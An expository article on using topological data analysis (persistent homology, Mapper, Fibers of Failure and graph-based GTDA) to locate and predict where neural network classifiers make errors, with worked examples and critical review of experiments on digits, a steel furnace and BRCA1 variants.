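# Topological data analysis for mapping where AI models fail

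## Failure, activation space and the two topological tools

Topological data analysis is a branch of applied mathematics that describes the shape of a set of points, including how many clusters they form and whether they close into loops or enclose cavities. Its methods need only a distance between any two points, so they work even in spaces of thousands of dimensions. Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, produce such sets because each input gives rise to a list of numbers inside the network, and each list can be treated as a point. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) surveys the research on these points and identifies two tools as the most relevant so far. Persistent homology records which clusters, loops and cavities appear and disappear as one connects points that are farther and farther apart. Mapper condenses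 the points into a graph whose nodes are small clusters.

One hope is that these tools can show where a model makes mistakes. A model that answers 95% of inputs correctly may make its errors at random or mostly on a few kinds of input, and its accuracy is 95% either way. If the errors are concentrated, they may occupy a recognisable region of activation space. An engineer could then inspect that region, and new inputs that land in it could trigger a warning.

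### Activation space

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer of 128 neurons therefore turns one input into 128 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 128-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Ten thousand inputs make a cloud of ten thousand points. An analyst can also combine layers. *Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) combined three layers of a handwritten-digit classifier, with 9,216, 128 and 128 neurons, into a 9,472-dimensional space.

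Training determines which inputs lie close together in this space. A classifier must separate its classes by the last layer, so inputs that it processes similarly tend to be neighbours even when their pixels differ a lot. Activations therefore look more promising than raw inputs for locating failures.

It also sets a limit, because training does not push the network to preserve distinctions that its task does not require. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier only on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped heavily with the cats'. A distance-based detector, which scores an input by how far its activation lies from those of the training data, reached 0.537 at detecting the dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Persistent homology and Mapper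 describe the shape of the same activations, so they cannot separate two kinds of input that fill the same region in the same way.

### Wrong outputs, unfamiliar inputs, tampered inputs

Studies of unreliable models often treat failures, out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and tampered inputs as one target. A failure is a wrong or unwanted output, so it describes what the model did. The other two terms describe where the input came from. An OOD input comes from a different source than the training data. A tampered input is one that somebody altered on purpose to make the model misbehave, for instance an image with changes too small for a person to notice.

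Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of OOD input. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the model has never had as an option, so a classifier has to fail because none of its possible answers is correct. Under covariate shift, the input looks different but the right label is still available, as when a handwriting classifier receives typed characters, so the classifier may well succeed.

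Much work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection assumes that a model will fail on inputs unlike its training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to how neural networks can estimate their own uncertainty, justifies OOD detection on the grounds that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, shows clear counterexamples. They brightened small photographs from the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, by increasing factors. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original photographs to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Yet it still classified one cat correctly at the highest brightness, and it classified an unaltered frog from the same set as a ship. An OOD detector that flagged the cat and passed the frog would have correctly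 identified which image was out of distribution, but it would have been wrong both times about whether the classifier failed.

Both cases occur in practice. The digit classifier in *Fibres of Failure* correctly classified 99.05% of 10,000 clean test images and 40.45% of the same images after the researchers flipped a quarter of the pixels at random. It therefore made 95 errors on familiar digits and gave 4,045 correct answers on corrupted ones. Models can fail even on their training data, the most familiar inputs of all. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

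Guérin and colleagues then measured the effect of this mismatch. They simulated a flawless OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD input and accepts every familiar one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch across 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. In the most favourable case, where the OOD images belonged to new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments, all of them on familiar images. When the OOD images were altered photographs or deliberate attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had handled correctly. Tampering does not always cause failure, since an attack can leave the classifier's answer unchanged.

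They conclude that researchers should judge a safety monitor by the errors it catches. This seems right for a classifier with labelled test data. Errors are also clearly defined, since an answer is either correct or not, whereas nobody can say at which brightness a photograph becomes OOD (the classifier still gets four in five right at the first step). OOD detection is still useful where correct answers are expensive to obtain, or where an operator wants to know whether the incoming data have changed, regardless of the model's answers. But success at detecting OOD inputs is at most indirect evidence that a monitor catches failures.

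### Describing, finding, predicting

What an analyst does with failures can also differ, and the evidence that would count as success differs with it.

To describe known failures, an analyst takes outputs already marked as wrong and examines where they lie in activation space and what they have in common. To find failure groups, the analyst searches a whole evaluated test set for sets of similar inputs on which the model errs more often than average. To predict failure, the analyst computes a score for one new, unlabeled input and treats a high score as a warning.

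A striking picture of a model's errors is weak evidence that the method can predict new ones, because colouring the errors requires labels that a new input doesn't have. Group-finding has a different weakness: anyone who examines enough groups will find some with high error rates by chance. If a model errs on 10% of its inputs and an analyst draws groups of 15 at random, about one group in 18 will contain four or more errors, a rate of at least 27%. A failure group is therefore credible only once its error rate has held up on inputs that weren't used in the search.

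### AUROC and the confidence baseline

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms, so two detectors are hard to compare at any single threshold. Researchers therefore usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) interprets the AUROC as the probability that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one.

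Suppose a detector assigns scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong answers, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to three correct ones. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

An AUROC can describe a detector of errors, OOD inputs or tampering, so it cannot be interpreted without knowing which of these the researchers counted as bad. It also does not depend on how rare the bad cases are. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, even a detector with a high AUROC may raise more false alarms than true ones.

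The simplest score to compare against is the model's own confidence. A classifier's last layer produces a number z_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The model predicts the class with the largest share, and that share is its confidence. Low confidence is a warning that the prediction may be wrong, and this method requires no computation beyond running the model.

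Confidence is a poor guide when taken at face value. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its average confidence was 91%. They also found high confidence in wrong answers on three image datasets and one set of film reviews.

| Task | Share of wrong answers | Mean confidence on wrong answers | AUROC for detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
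| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 11.9% | 74% | 0.82 |

The last column shows why the baseline still works. The 86% confidence on misclassified digits is misleadingly high, but correct digits get even higher values, which is enough to rank them. The digits also illustrate the problem with rare errors. When errors are the cases to find, the area under the precision-recall curve, which does account for their rarity, was only 0.48, compared with 0.017 for a random detector.

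Hendrycks and Gimpel's results varied more on OOD inputs. Confidence separated digits from other handwritten characters with an AUROC of 0.96. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was only 0.61 for detecting weblog text, which is close in style to newswire. Nine years later, Li and colleagues still called such confidence scores highly competitive, in a paper that otherwise argues against the whole approach.

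The choice of target can change which detector performs better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares confidence with GradNorm, a detector built on the model's gradients, by their false positive rates at a fixed detection rate. Confidence did 27.54% worse when every ordinary validation image counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. The usual evaluation had penalised confidence for being low on familiar images that the model got wrong, even though low confidence on those images is useful for detecting failures. A topological score may therefore be better than confidence at detecting OOD inputs but worse at detecting errors.

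### Persistent homology

A shape built from scattered points has many small gaps and tunnels, most of them accidents of where the points lie. In *Topological Persistence and Simplification*, Edelsbrunner, Letscher and Zomorodian (2002) introduced persistence, along with a fast algorithm, to separate these accidents from real features of shapes in three-dimensional space. They proposed growing the shape and ranking each feature by how long it survives, treating long-lived features as real and short-lived ones as noise. Related ideas had appeared during the 1990s.

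For activations, the usual growing shape is the Vietoris–Rips complex. *A fractal dimension for measures via persistent homology* (Adams, Aminian and colleagues, 2018) defines it, for a given distance r, as a collection of building blocks, one for every set of points in which no two lie farther than r apart. Two such points make an edge, three make a filled triangle, four make a solid tetrahedron, and so on.

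No single value of r is right. If r is too small, every point is isolated, and if it is too large, all the points merge into one cluster. Persistent homology avoids the choice by increasing r from zero and recording when features appear and vanish. Blocks are added as r grows and are never removed. A new edge may join two clusters or close a loop, and a filled triangle may later fill in that loop. Each feature gets a bar that runs from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it vanishes, so the bar's length is the feature's lifetime. The full set of bars is called the barcode. Some researchers plot the same pairs of distances as dots in a persistence diagram. Within the barcode, H0 contains the bars for connected clusters, H1 those for loops and H2 those for cavities, though the computation required rises steeply for H2.

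In a layer with a single neuron, six inputs could have activations of 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, which are six points on a line.

- At r = 0 there are six clusters of one point each, so six H0 bars begin.
- At r = 1 four edges enter at once: 0–1, 1–2, 10–11 and 11–12. Each merges two clusters and ends one bar. Two clusters remain, {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}.
- Up to r = 8 no further clusters merge. Then the edge 2–10 enters, joins the two clusters and ends a fifth bar.
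- The last cluster never merges with anything. Its bar is infinite, and analysts leave it out of averages.

The finite H0 bars therefore have lengths 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8, with a mean lifetime of 12/5 = 2.4. The long bar reflects the wide gap between two clusters, and the short ones the spacing within them. Some authors grow a ball around each point and record the radius at which two balls touch, which halves every number, so lifetimes from different studies can be compared only after checking which convention each study uses.

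The six points have no H1 bars, because on a line each triangle fills at the same moment as its longest edge enters. The four corners of a square with side length 1 have one H1 bar. At r = 1, the four sides enter and form a loop around an empty middle. At r = √2, about 1.41, the diagonals enter, triangles fill the middle, and the loop vanishes after a lifetime of about 0.41.

Adams and colleagues state that the finite H0 bars of the Vietoris–Rips complex have exactly the lengths of the edges in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of edges that connects all the points. Kruskal's algorithm builds this tree by going through all pairs of points from the closest to the farthest, keeping an edge if it connects two clusters that are still separate and skipping it otherwise. Each edge it keeps merges two clusters, which ends one H0 bar. *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal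 Direction* (2026) uses this procedure to prove that the lengths match.

For n points, the finite part of H0 consists only of n − 1 of the distances between them. It therefore takes little computation and is closely related to the scores that distance-based detectors produce. Success with H0 alone is weak evidence that topology adds something ordinary distances lack, and loops in H1 would be stronger evidence.

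The mean lifetime of a barcode can be the same whether an added input lies far from the clusters or inside one. Adding a seventh input to the six at 6, far from both clusters, changes the bars to 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4 and lowers the mean lifetime to 2. Adding it at 1.5 instead, in the middle of a cluster, gives bars of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 and 8, and the mean is also 2. The means must match on a line because the bars always add up to the distance between the outermost points, but they need not match in higher dimensions. The longest bar does distinguish the two cases, at 4 and 8. However, a barcode describes the whole set, so it gives a batch score rather than a per-input score, and a change in it need not identify the input that caused it.

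### Mapper

Unlike the barcode, Mapper can take into account whether the model answered correctly. In *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets*, Singh, Memoli and Carlsson (2007) introduced it as a way to cluster data piece by piece, guided by a function the analyst chooses. They left the choice of clustering algorithm open. The function, called the lens, assigns a number to every point. For studying failures, the natural lens is the model's prediction error.

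The algorithm has four steps.

1. Compute the lens value of every point.
2. Divide the range of lens values into bins that overlap, so that some points fall into two neighbouring bins.
3. Within each bin, cluster the points by their distance in activation space. Each cluster becomes a node of the graph.
4. Draw an edge between two nodes whenever they share a point.

Carlsson and colleagues give a formula for the bins. If the lens values run from a to b and the analyst wants N bins with overlap p, the basic width is Δ = (b − a)/N, and bin number s runs from a + (s − 1 − p/2)Δ to a + (s + p/2)Δ. For errors between 0 and 1, two bins and an overlap of 0.4, the bins run from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 1, after trimming the ends that fall outside the range.

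Suppose the six points from before have errors 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, in order of position, and the clustering rule groups two points together when they are at most 3 apart.

| Bin of errors | Points in the bin | Nodes | Mean error in each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 0, 1, 10, 11 | {0, 1} and {10, 11} | 0.3 |
| 0.4 to 1 | 1, 2, 11, 12 | {1, 2} and {11, 12} | 0.7 |

The nodes {0, 1} and {1, 2} share the point 1, so an edge joins them. An edge also joins {10, 11} and {11, 12}, which share the point 11. No other nodes share a point, so the graph consists of two separate chains. Each chain leads from a low-error node to a high-error node, and the model has two failure groups.

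Simpler methods miss this. Sorting the inputs by error puts points 2 and 12 side by side at the top of the list, as if they were two cases of one problem, although they lie at opposite ends of activation space. Clustering the points without the lens gives {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, each with a mean error of 0.5, the same as the whole set, so neither cluster looks worse. The graph does depend on the analyst's settings. If the bins met at a single value and shared no points, the graph would split into four isolated nodes and no longer show which failures border on which successes. With a clustering cutoff of 9 or more, the two chains would merge into one.

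With prediction error as its lens, Mapper requires the correct answer for every point it sorts. A new input at 1.9 has a position but no error value yet, so Mapper cannot assign it to a bin or place it in the graph. One could raise an alarm because its nearest neighbour, the point 2, has an error of 0.9, but that would be a distance rule applied after Mapper had finished. Carlsson and colleagues also needed a second stage, in which they trained separate classifiers to recognise new inputs that resemble a failure group.

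## Fibers of Failure: sorting a digit classifier's errors with Mapper

Analysts were already using Mapper to inspect models before anyone published a method for doing so. Ayasdi, a company that sold Mapper software, built a graph of Medicare claims in which neighbouring nodes held medical providers with similar practices. Skycak's *Mapper Use-Cases at Ayasdi* describes how recolouring this graph by a fraud detector's false positive rate can reveal groups of providers on which the detector does badly. An Ayasdi slide deck, Bak's *Topology and Machine Learning*, also lists "Error/Debugging Info" as a possible lens, which, unlike colour, changes the graph's shape.

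In 2018, Carlsson and colleagues, one of whom worked at Ayasdi, published what was apparently the first paper to turn this idea into a complete method. In mathematics, a fibre is the set of inputs for which a function gives the same value. Their method looks for clusters among inputs with roughly the same error. A longer journal version, *Fibers of Failure* (Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues, 2020), adds an example from steelmaking.

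### How the method forms failure groups

The main experiment uses the digit classifier from the previous section, whose accuracy fell from 99.05% to 40.45% when a quarter of the pixels were flipped at random. The researchers trained it only on 60,000 clean images. They then pooled the 10,000 clean and 10,000 corrupted test images, shuffled them, and split them five different ways. For each split, they built a Mapper graph from 16,000 images and held out the other 4,000 for testing.

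The researchers used 9,472 activations as coordinates. They left out the network's last layer because its ten outputs are the probabilities of the ten digits, and including them would have made the distances depend directly on the network's answer. They also rescaled each activation by its variance so that a few neurons with large outputs would not dominate the distances.

They used four lenses:

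- the first principal component, which is the position of the image along the direction in which the points vary most;
- the probability that the network gives to the digit it predicts;
- the probability that it gives to the true digit, which serves as the measure of error (a low value is a bad error);
- the true digit itself.

With four lenses, a bin is a combination of ranges, one per lens, and two images share a bin only if they are close on all four. The clustering and linking work as before.

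The software then merges nodes into larger groups by community detection, which finds densely connected parts of a graph. It uses error again here, treating an edge as strong if the two nodes it joins have similar mean errors and as weak if they don't. Hierarchical clustering uses these edge strengths to build a tree of possible groupings, and the software picks the grouping with the best modularity, a score that is higher when there are many connections inside groups and few between them. The researchers kept every group with at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05%.

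This accuracy cutoff is lenient. A group of 105 images with a single mistake would count as a failure group. So would a group with 90% accuracy, which is much better than the network's average of about 70% on the mixed images.

Four of the graphs yielded 41 groups each, and the fifth yielded 37. On average, the groups in a graph held a total of 4,937 images, or about 123 per group. These included roughly 62% of the graph's corrupted images and only about ten clean ones.

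Because the groups contain only ten clean images, the experiment mapped errors caused by one kind of noise and can show little about failures on familiar inputs. A graph contains about 8,000 clean images, and at an error rate of 0.95% the network should get about 76 of them wrong. Even if all ten clean images in the groups were mistakes, the groups would have captured only about one in seven of these. There may be too few mistakes to form groups, since 76 spread over ten digits is fewer than eight per digit, and a group needs 15 images.

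### Three groups of noisy fives

The researchers looked more closely at the digit 5. They compared three failure groups, numbered 30, 40 and 47, with group 50, where the network did well. In all three, the network favoured 8, with a mean probability between 0.5 and 0.9. In group 30 it still gave noticeable probability to the correct answer, and in group 40 it also often suggested 2 and 3.

"Fibers of Failure" uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to find which neurons set these groups apart. This statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a quantity in two samples, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the neurons with the largest gaps, the paper shows saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a neuron. A blank map means the neuron's output was zero.

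Neuron 81, which seems to respond to features of a 5, had blank maps for 61% of the images in group 30, 84% in group 47 and 92% in group 40. Neuron 89, which seems to respond to a 3, had almost no blank maps in any group. For neurons that respond to an 8, the influential pixels were often noise that closed the open loops of a handwritten 5. So the network failed on these images because the evidence for a 5 disappeared and the noise supplied evidence for an 8.

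An engineer could act on this diagnosis, but it is harder to judge how much Mapper contributed to it. Counting which digits the network confuses would have shown that it mistakes noisy fives for eights. Mapper's groups also separate fives that the network half recognises from fives that it misses entirely, but the method was bound to do this because it used the probability of the true digit as a lens.

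### Correcting new images

Placing a new image in the graph requires its true digit, so the second stage uses one classifier per failure group, trained to distinguish the group's members from all other images. When one of these classifiers recognises a new image, a correction layer replaces the network's answer with the group's true digit. For example, it labels an image as a 5 if the image resembles the fives that the network mistook for eights.

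This works only if all members of a group share a true digit, which is why the true digit is a lens. Carlsson and colleagues tried three kinds of simple classifier in the preprint, but the journal version reports only logistic regression. They tested the classifiers on the 4,000 images left out of each graph and on 10,000 newly corrupted images.

| Method | Accuracy on left-out images, half of them clean | Accuracy on newly corrupted images | Clean images among those corrected |
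|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 69.40% | 41.14% | – |
| With linear support vector machines | 75.83% | 60.47% | 0.32% |
| With logistic regression | 75.45% | 59.57% | 0.21% |
| With naive Bayes | 73.33% | 48.34% | 6.85% |

The best version correctly classified 1,933 more of the 10,000 newly corrupted images, but still got 3,953 wrong. It also rarely interfered with clean images, which matters because the network already classifies almost all of those correctly.

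### What the lenses build in

According to the preprint, using prediction error as a lens "guarantees" groups that are homogeneous in their error. This helps the correction layer, but it also means that uniform error within a group is a result of the method, not a discovery about the classifier. Images with very different errors never share a bin, and the community detection then tends to merge nodes whose errors match. If a random tenth of the images were assigned high errors, Mapper would still sort them into the high-error bins, and every node there would have a uniformly high error. Patches of high-error nodes in the graph are therefore not evidence that failures cluster.

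For predicting failures, it matters whether a group occupies its own region of activation space, away from images that the network handles well. The lens does not guarantee this. One could test for it by shuffling the error values among images of the same digit and rerunning the method. If the real groups were no tighter than the shuffled ones, the errors would not cluster beyond what the lenses impose. Neither version of the paper includes such a test. The gain on left-out images is indirect evidence, since the classifiers must have learned something that carries over to new images. But they may have learned to recognise noisy fives in general, including those that the network gets right.

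The number of groups also depends on settings that a reader can't check. Neither version gives the number of bins or their overlap, and the grouping step is a patented part of Ayasdi's commercial software. The survey *Topological Data Analysis in smart manufacturing* (2023) calls the choice of lens, bins and clustering algorithm the main obstacle to using Mapper in practice, because how interpretable the result is depends entirely on that choice.

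In *Confidence Graphs*, an open-source imitation of Fibers of Failure, Van Veen and Facure trained a network to tell 3 from 5 and applied Mapper to 1,902 test images, with error and the network's uncertainty as lenses. They divided each lens into ten bins, which gives 100 combinations, and set the clustering algorithm to find two clusters in each. Fifty combinations contained enough images to cluster, so the graph has 100 nodes, though the network had made only about 19 mistakes. The settings are hard to pin down even with open code, because the notebook's text gives a 10% overlap and three clusters per bin, while the code uses 50% and two.

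### New noise on old digits

The researchers measured the headline gain, from 41.14% to 60.47%, on images made by corrupting the same 10,000 MNIST test digits again with new noise. Most of these digits had already been in the graph, with different noise and their true labels, when the classifiers learned to recognise the groups.

The left-out images are a stricter test, because the classifiers had not been trained on another corrupted version of the same digit image. About half of the left-out images are corrupted, and the support vector machines corrected almost no clean ones, so the support vector machines' overall gain of 6.43 percentage points means a gain of about 13 points on corrupted images, compared with 19 on the newly corrupted set. Logistic regression shows the same gap, with gains of about 12 points on the left-out corrupted images and 18 on the new ones. But naive Bayes, a cruder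 method that fits individual training images less closely, gained about 8 points on the left-out corrupted images and 7 on the new ones.

We would expect this pattern if the two linear methods had partly memorised individual digits, but it isn't proof, because the researchers retrained the classifiers before the second test and may have used more data. Still, 13 points seems a safer estimate than 19 of how much the correction layer would help with handwriting from new people. Even 13 may be slightly high, because many left-out images had a clean version in the graph, and the researchers chose the classifiers' settings by their performance on these same left-out images. Keeping all versions of a digit on the same side of the split would have removed most of the doubt.

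### The comparisons that are missing

The correction layer learns from thousands of noisy images with known labels. The obvious alternative is to continue training the network on those images, but neither version of the paper tests this.

The journal version takes its noise method from *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), a benchmark of MNIST digits corrupted in various ways. That paper found that fine-tuning on any single corruption restores nearly full accuracy. For impulse noise, the type used here, accuracy rose from 95.20% to 98.72%. The starting accuracy shows that this noise was much milder than the journal version's, so fine-tuning might do less well on images with a quarter of the pixels flipped. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhou, Song and Cheung, 2017), which Carlsson and colleagues cite for the harm that distortion does, found that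 training on blurred or noisy digits cut the error rate substantially. Retraining from scratch, which took about 20 minutes, worked better than fine-tuning when the distortion was strong.

Carlsson and colleagues deliberately left the network unchanged, and an operator may have good reasons to do the same, such as other systems that depend on its current behaviour. A fair test would then compare their method with other layers added on top of the network. One could train ten classifiers on the same images, one for each true digit, without forming any failure groups. One could also form groups by ordinary clustering within each digit and use them in the same correction step. Neither version of the paper reports either comparison, though the journal version cites work on hyperspectral images for Mapper's merits relative to standard methods. The accuracy gain is real, but without these comparisons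 it is unclear how much of it Mapper contributed.

It is also unclear whether the layer would help with any other noise, because Carlsson and colleagues built and tested their groups with the same noise. Unseen noise is a harder test. When Mu and Gilmer fine-tuned their network on all but one of 31 corruptions, average accuracy on the one left out rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

### Electricity use in a steel furnace

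The example Carlsson and colleagues added in 2020 has a cleaner test. An electric arc furnace melts scrap in batches called heats, and a small neural network predicts how much electricity each heat will consume. The researchers trained the network on 9,533 heats from about two years of production and tested it on the next 2,384, so no test heat could have influenced the groups.

Each point here is a heat rather than a set of activations, and its 48 coordinates include the weights of the raw materials and the duration of each stage. The lenses were the first principal component, the prediction error and the true consumption. Mapper produced 88 groups of at least 15 heats, which together covered 82% of the training data. Because the groups cover so much of the data, they are better understood as types of heat across the whole production than as a set of failures.

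Because the network outputs a quantity, the correction layer subtracts a group's average error instead of replacing a label. If the network overestimates the heats in a group by 2,000 kWh on average, the layer lowers the network's prediction for a similar new heat by 2,000 kWh. The researchers allowed a group's classifier to make corrections only if the heats it picked out in the training data had an average error of the same sign as the group's and of similar size.

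| Measure on the test heats | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1,988 kWh | 1,867 kWh |
| Average error | −70 kWh | −81 kWh |
| Largest overestimate | 6,520 kWh | 7,123 kWh |

The spread of the errors shrank by 121 kWh, or 6%, but the worst overestimate grew. Carlsson and colleagues consider the gain too small to matter in practice. It equals the effect of about 300 kg of scrap, which could be within the scales' margin of error.

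The researchers got more from inspecting four large groups. On average, the network overestimated energy use by more than 2,000 kWh per heat in two of them and underestimated it by more than 2,700 in the other two. The researchers compared each group with all other heats, variable by variable, and found that two of the seven raw material types were among the variables that differed most in all four groups. The network already receives the weights of these materials as inputs, so it apparently models their effect on energy use poorly. This gives the plant's engineers something specific to investigate, but the researchers did not change the model and check whether its errors fell.

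## Mapping the predictions of gene, image and X-ray models

Fibers of Failure can map only inputs whose correct answers are known, because it uses error as a lens. *Topological structure of complex predictions* (Liu, Dey and Gleich, 2022) describes graph-based topological data analysis (GTDA), which uses the model's class probabilities as lenses instead. Every input has these, labelled or not, so GTDA can place a new input on the map among training inputs with known labels. If the labels around it differ from the model's prediction, the prediction is suspect. In the paper's study of gene mutations, GTDA identified a classifier's errors with an AUROC of 0.90.

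### Why many lenses break Mapper

The digit maps in the previous section used four lenses. One lens per class quickly becomes too many, because Mapper creates a bin for every combination of ranges. Ten classes with ten ranges each give ten billion bins, while Imagenette, a collection of photographs in ten easy classes, has 13,394 images. Nearly all the bins are empty, and most of the others hold too few images to form clusters or to overlap with a neighbouring bin. A confident classifier also puts most class probabilities close to 0 or 1, where bins of equal width can't separate them.

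Liu and colleagues ran ordinary Mapper on Imagenette using the classifier's raw class scores, which are more spread out than probabilities. About 28% of the images ended up in tiny components or in no cluster. The rest formed ten large components, one per class, with no obvious subgroups. Some images were lost because the clustering algorithm discards isolated points as noise. The paper gives only one distance cutoff for these images. A looser cutoff might have kept more of them, but it would not have filled the empty combinations.

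### How GTDA builds its graph

GTDA starts from a neighbour graph, which links each input to those with the most similar activations. For Imagenette, the researchers took each image's 2,048 activations from a late layer of a classifier, compressed them to 128 coordinates and linked the image to its five nearest neighbours. An analyst can also start from an existing graph, such as one that links products bought together. The algorithm then has five steps.

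1. Smooth the class probabilities over the graph, so that they don't jump between adjacent points. Each round mixes half of a point's original probabilities with half of its neighbours' current average. After 5 or 10 rounds, rescale each class to run from 0 to 1.
2. Take a connected piece of the graph and find the class whose probability varies most within it. Cut the piece at the middle of that range, but let the lower half extend slightly past the middle, so that some points can fall into both halves.
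3. Within each half, keep only the edges between its own points. Every part that still hangs together becomes a new piece. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a piece is small enough (25 points for Imagenette) or its probabilities barely differ.
4. Merge any piece of five points or fewer with the adjacent piece whose probabilities are most similar. The pieces that remain are the nodes of the GTDA graph, and an edge joins two nodes if they share a point, as in Mapper.
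5. If a connected group has five nodes or fewer, link it to another group. The link follows the edge of the neighbour graph whose two ends have the most similar probabilities.

GTDA splits on one class at a time, and only where there are points, so it never creates empty combinations. It processed 1.3 million images with 2,000 lenses in about seven hours. In their survey, Ballester and colleagues describe GTDA as building on Mapper but taking graphs as input instead of point clouds.

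Changing the lens also removes the circularity of Fibers of Failure, whose lenses force errors to be similar within a node. GTDA guarantees only that the predictions in a node are similar, so a node full of errors is a finding about the model. That finding may not be surprising, though, because many such nodes lie where two classes have similar probabilities, and the model's low confidence already marks those inputs as risky.

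The method still has eight settings. The maximum piece size and the overlap matter most, and Liu and colleagues adjusted both by hand until the drawing was readable. On a graph of Amazon products, their main findings held for maximum sizes between 100 and 200 and for overlaps between 0.5% and 1.5%. Much larger values mixed different classes.

### Turning the graph into an error estimate

To estimate errors, Liu and colleagues spread the training labels from point to point. They first convert the GTDA graph back into a graph of individual inputs. They keep an edge of the neighbour graph if both its ends lie in the same GTDA node, and add back the links from step 5.

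Each training point starts with a value of 1 for its own label and 0 for every other label. All remaining points start with 0 for every label. In each round, a point's new values are

½ × (its starting values) + ½ × (the average of its neighbours' current values).

After 10 or 20 rounds, the algorithm rescales each point's values to add up to 1. The estimated error is 1 minus the value for the model's predicted label.

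Suppose a classifier predicts that a new mutation is harmless. Its three neighbours are training mutations, two harmful and one harmless. After one round, the new mutation has a value of ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ for harmful and ½ × ⅓ = ⅙ for harmless. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives ⅔ and ⅓, so the estimated error is 1 − ⅓ = ⅔. Later rounds bring in labels from farther away, at half the weight for each extra step.

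The model's probabilities affect this calculation only indirectly, by influencing which edges of the neighbour graph are kept. The links from step 5 also follow edges of that graph, so the topology removes some connections between inputs but adds none. Its contribution to the estimate is therefore easy to isolate in principle, by running the same spreading on the full neighbour graph and measuring how much worse the result gets.

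In a first demonstration on 1,000 artificial points in three classes, the estimate reached an AUROC of 0.95. The model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus its probability for the predicted class, reached 0.87.

### Predicting which BRCA1 mutations are harmful

Some mutations of the gene BRCA1 greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, while many others do no harm. Liu and colleagues took 23,376 records of BRCA1 variants from ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their medical interpretations. They ran Enformer, a neural network that predicts gene activity from long stretches of DNA, on the sequence with and without each mutation. They used the changes in its 5,313 outputs as the variant's coordinates. They then trained a logistic regression on half the records to predict whether a variant is harmful. The errors in question come from this small classifier, not from Enformer.

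When there are only two labels, an analyst can also correct a suspected error by switching to the other label. Liu and colleagues did this whenever the estimated error was larger than the classifier's probability for its prediction.

| Measure | Classifier alone | With GTDA |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for finding errors | 0.66 (uncertainty) | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on training variants | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on test variants | 0.78 | 0.86 |

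The gain on test variants is more than 900 additional correct predictions. The gain on training variants means little, because the spreading starts from their correct labels.

The same problem may affect the AUROC. A training point keeps half of its own label in every round and gets some of it back through its neighbours, so its true label always ends up with more than half of the total. The estimated error is therefore above 0.5 if the classifier got the point wrong and below 0.5 if it got it right. This makes the AUROC on training points alone equal to 1, regardless of the graph's quality.

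The paper calls 0.90 the overall score but doesn't say whether this AUROC excludes the half of the variants used for training. If it includes them, about a fifth of the pairs it compares, each with one wrong and one right prediction, consist of two training variants, which the estimate ranks correctly by construction. Only about three in ten pairs consist of two test variants. The AUROC on test variants alone would probably be well below 0.90, though the higher test accuracy suggests it would still be well above chance.

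That test accuracy may also be unreliable, because the data seem to include most variants twice. According to NCBI, the US centre that runs ClinVar, the file with the harm labels lists most variants once for each of two versions of the human reference genome. Liu and colleagues read each sequence from whichever version the record specified, which suggests that they kept both records. All eight totals in their table of mutation types are also even numbers, as one would expect if most variants came in pairs. This evidence is circumstantial. Duplicates would matter because both records describe the same mutation, so they should have almost the same coordinates and the same label.

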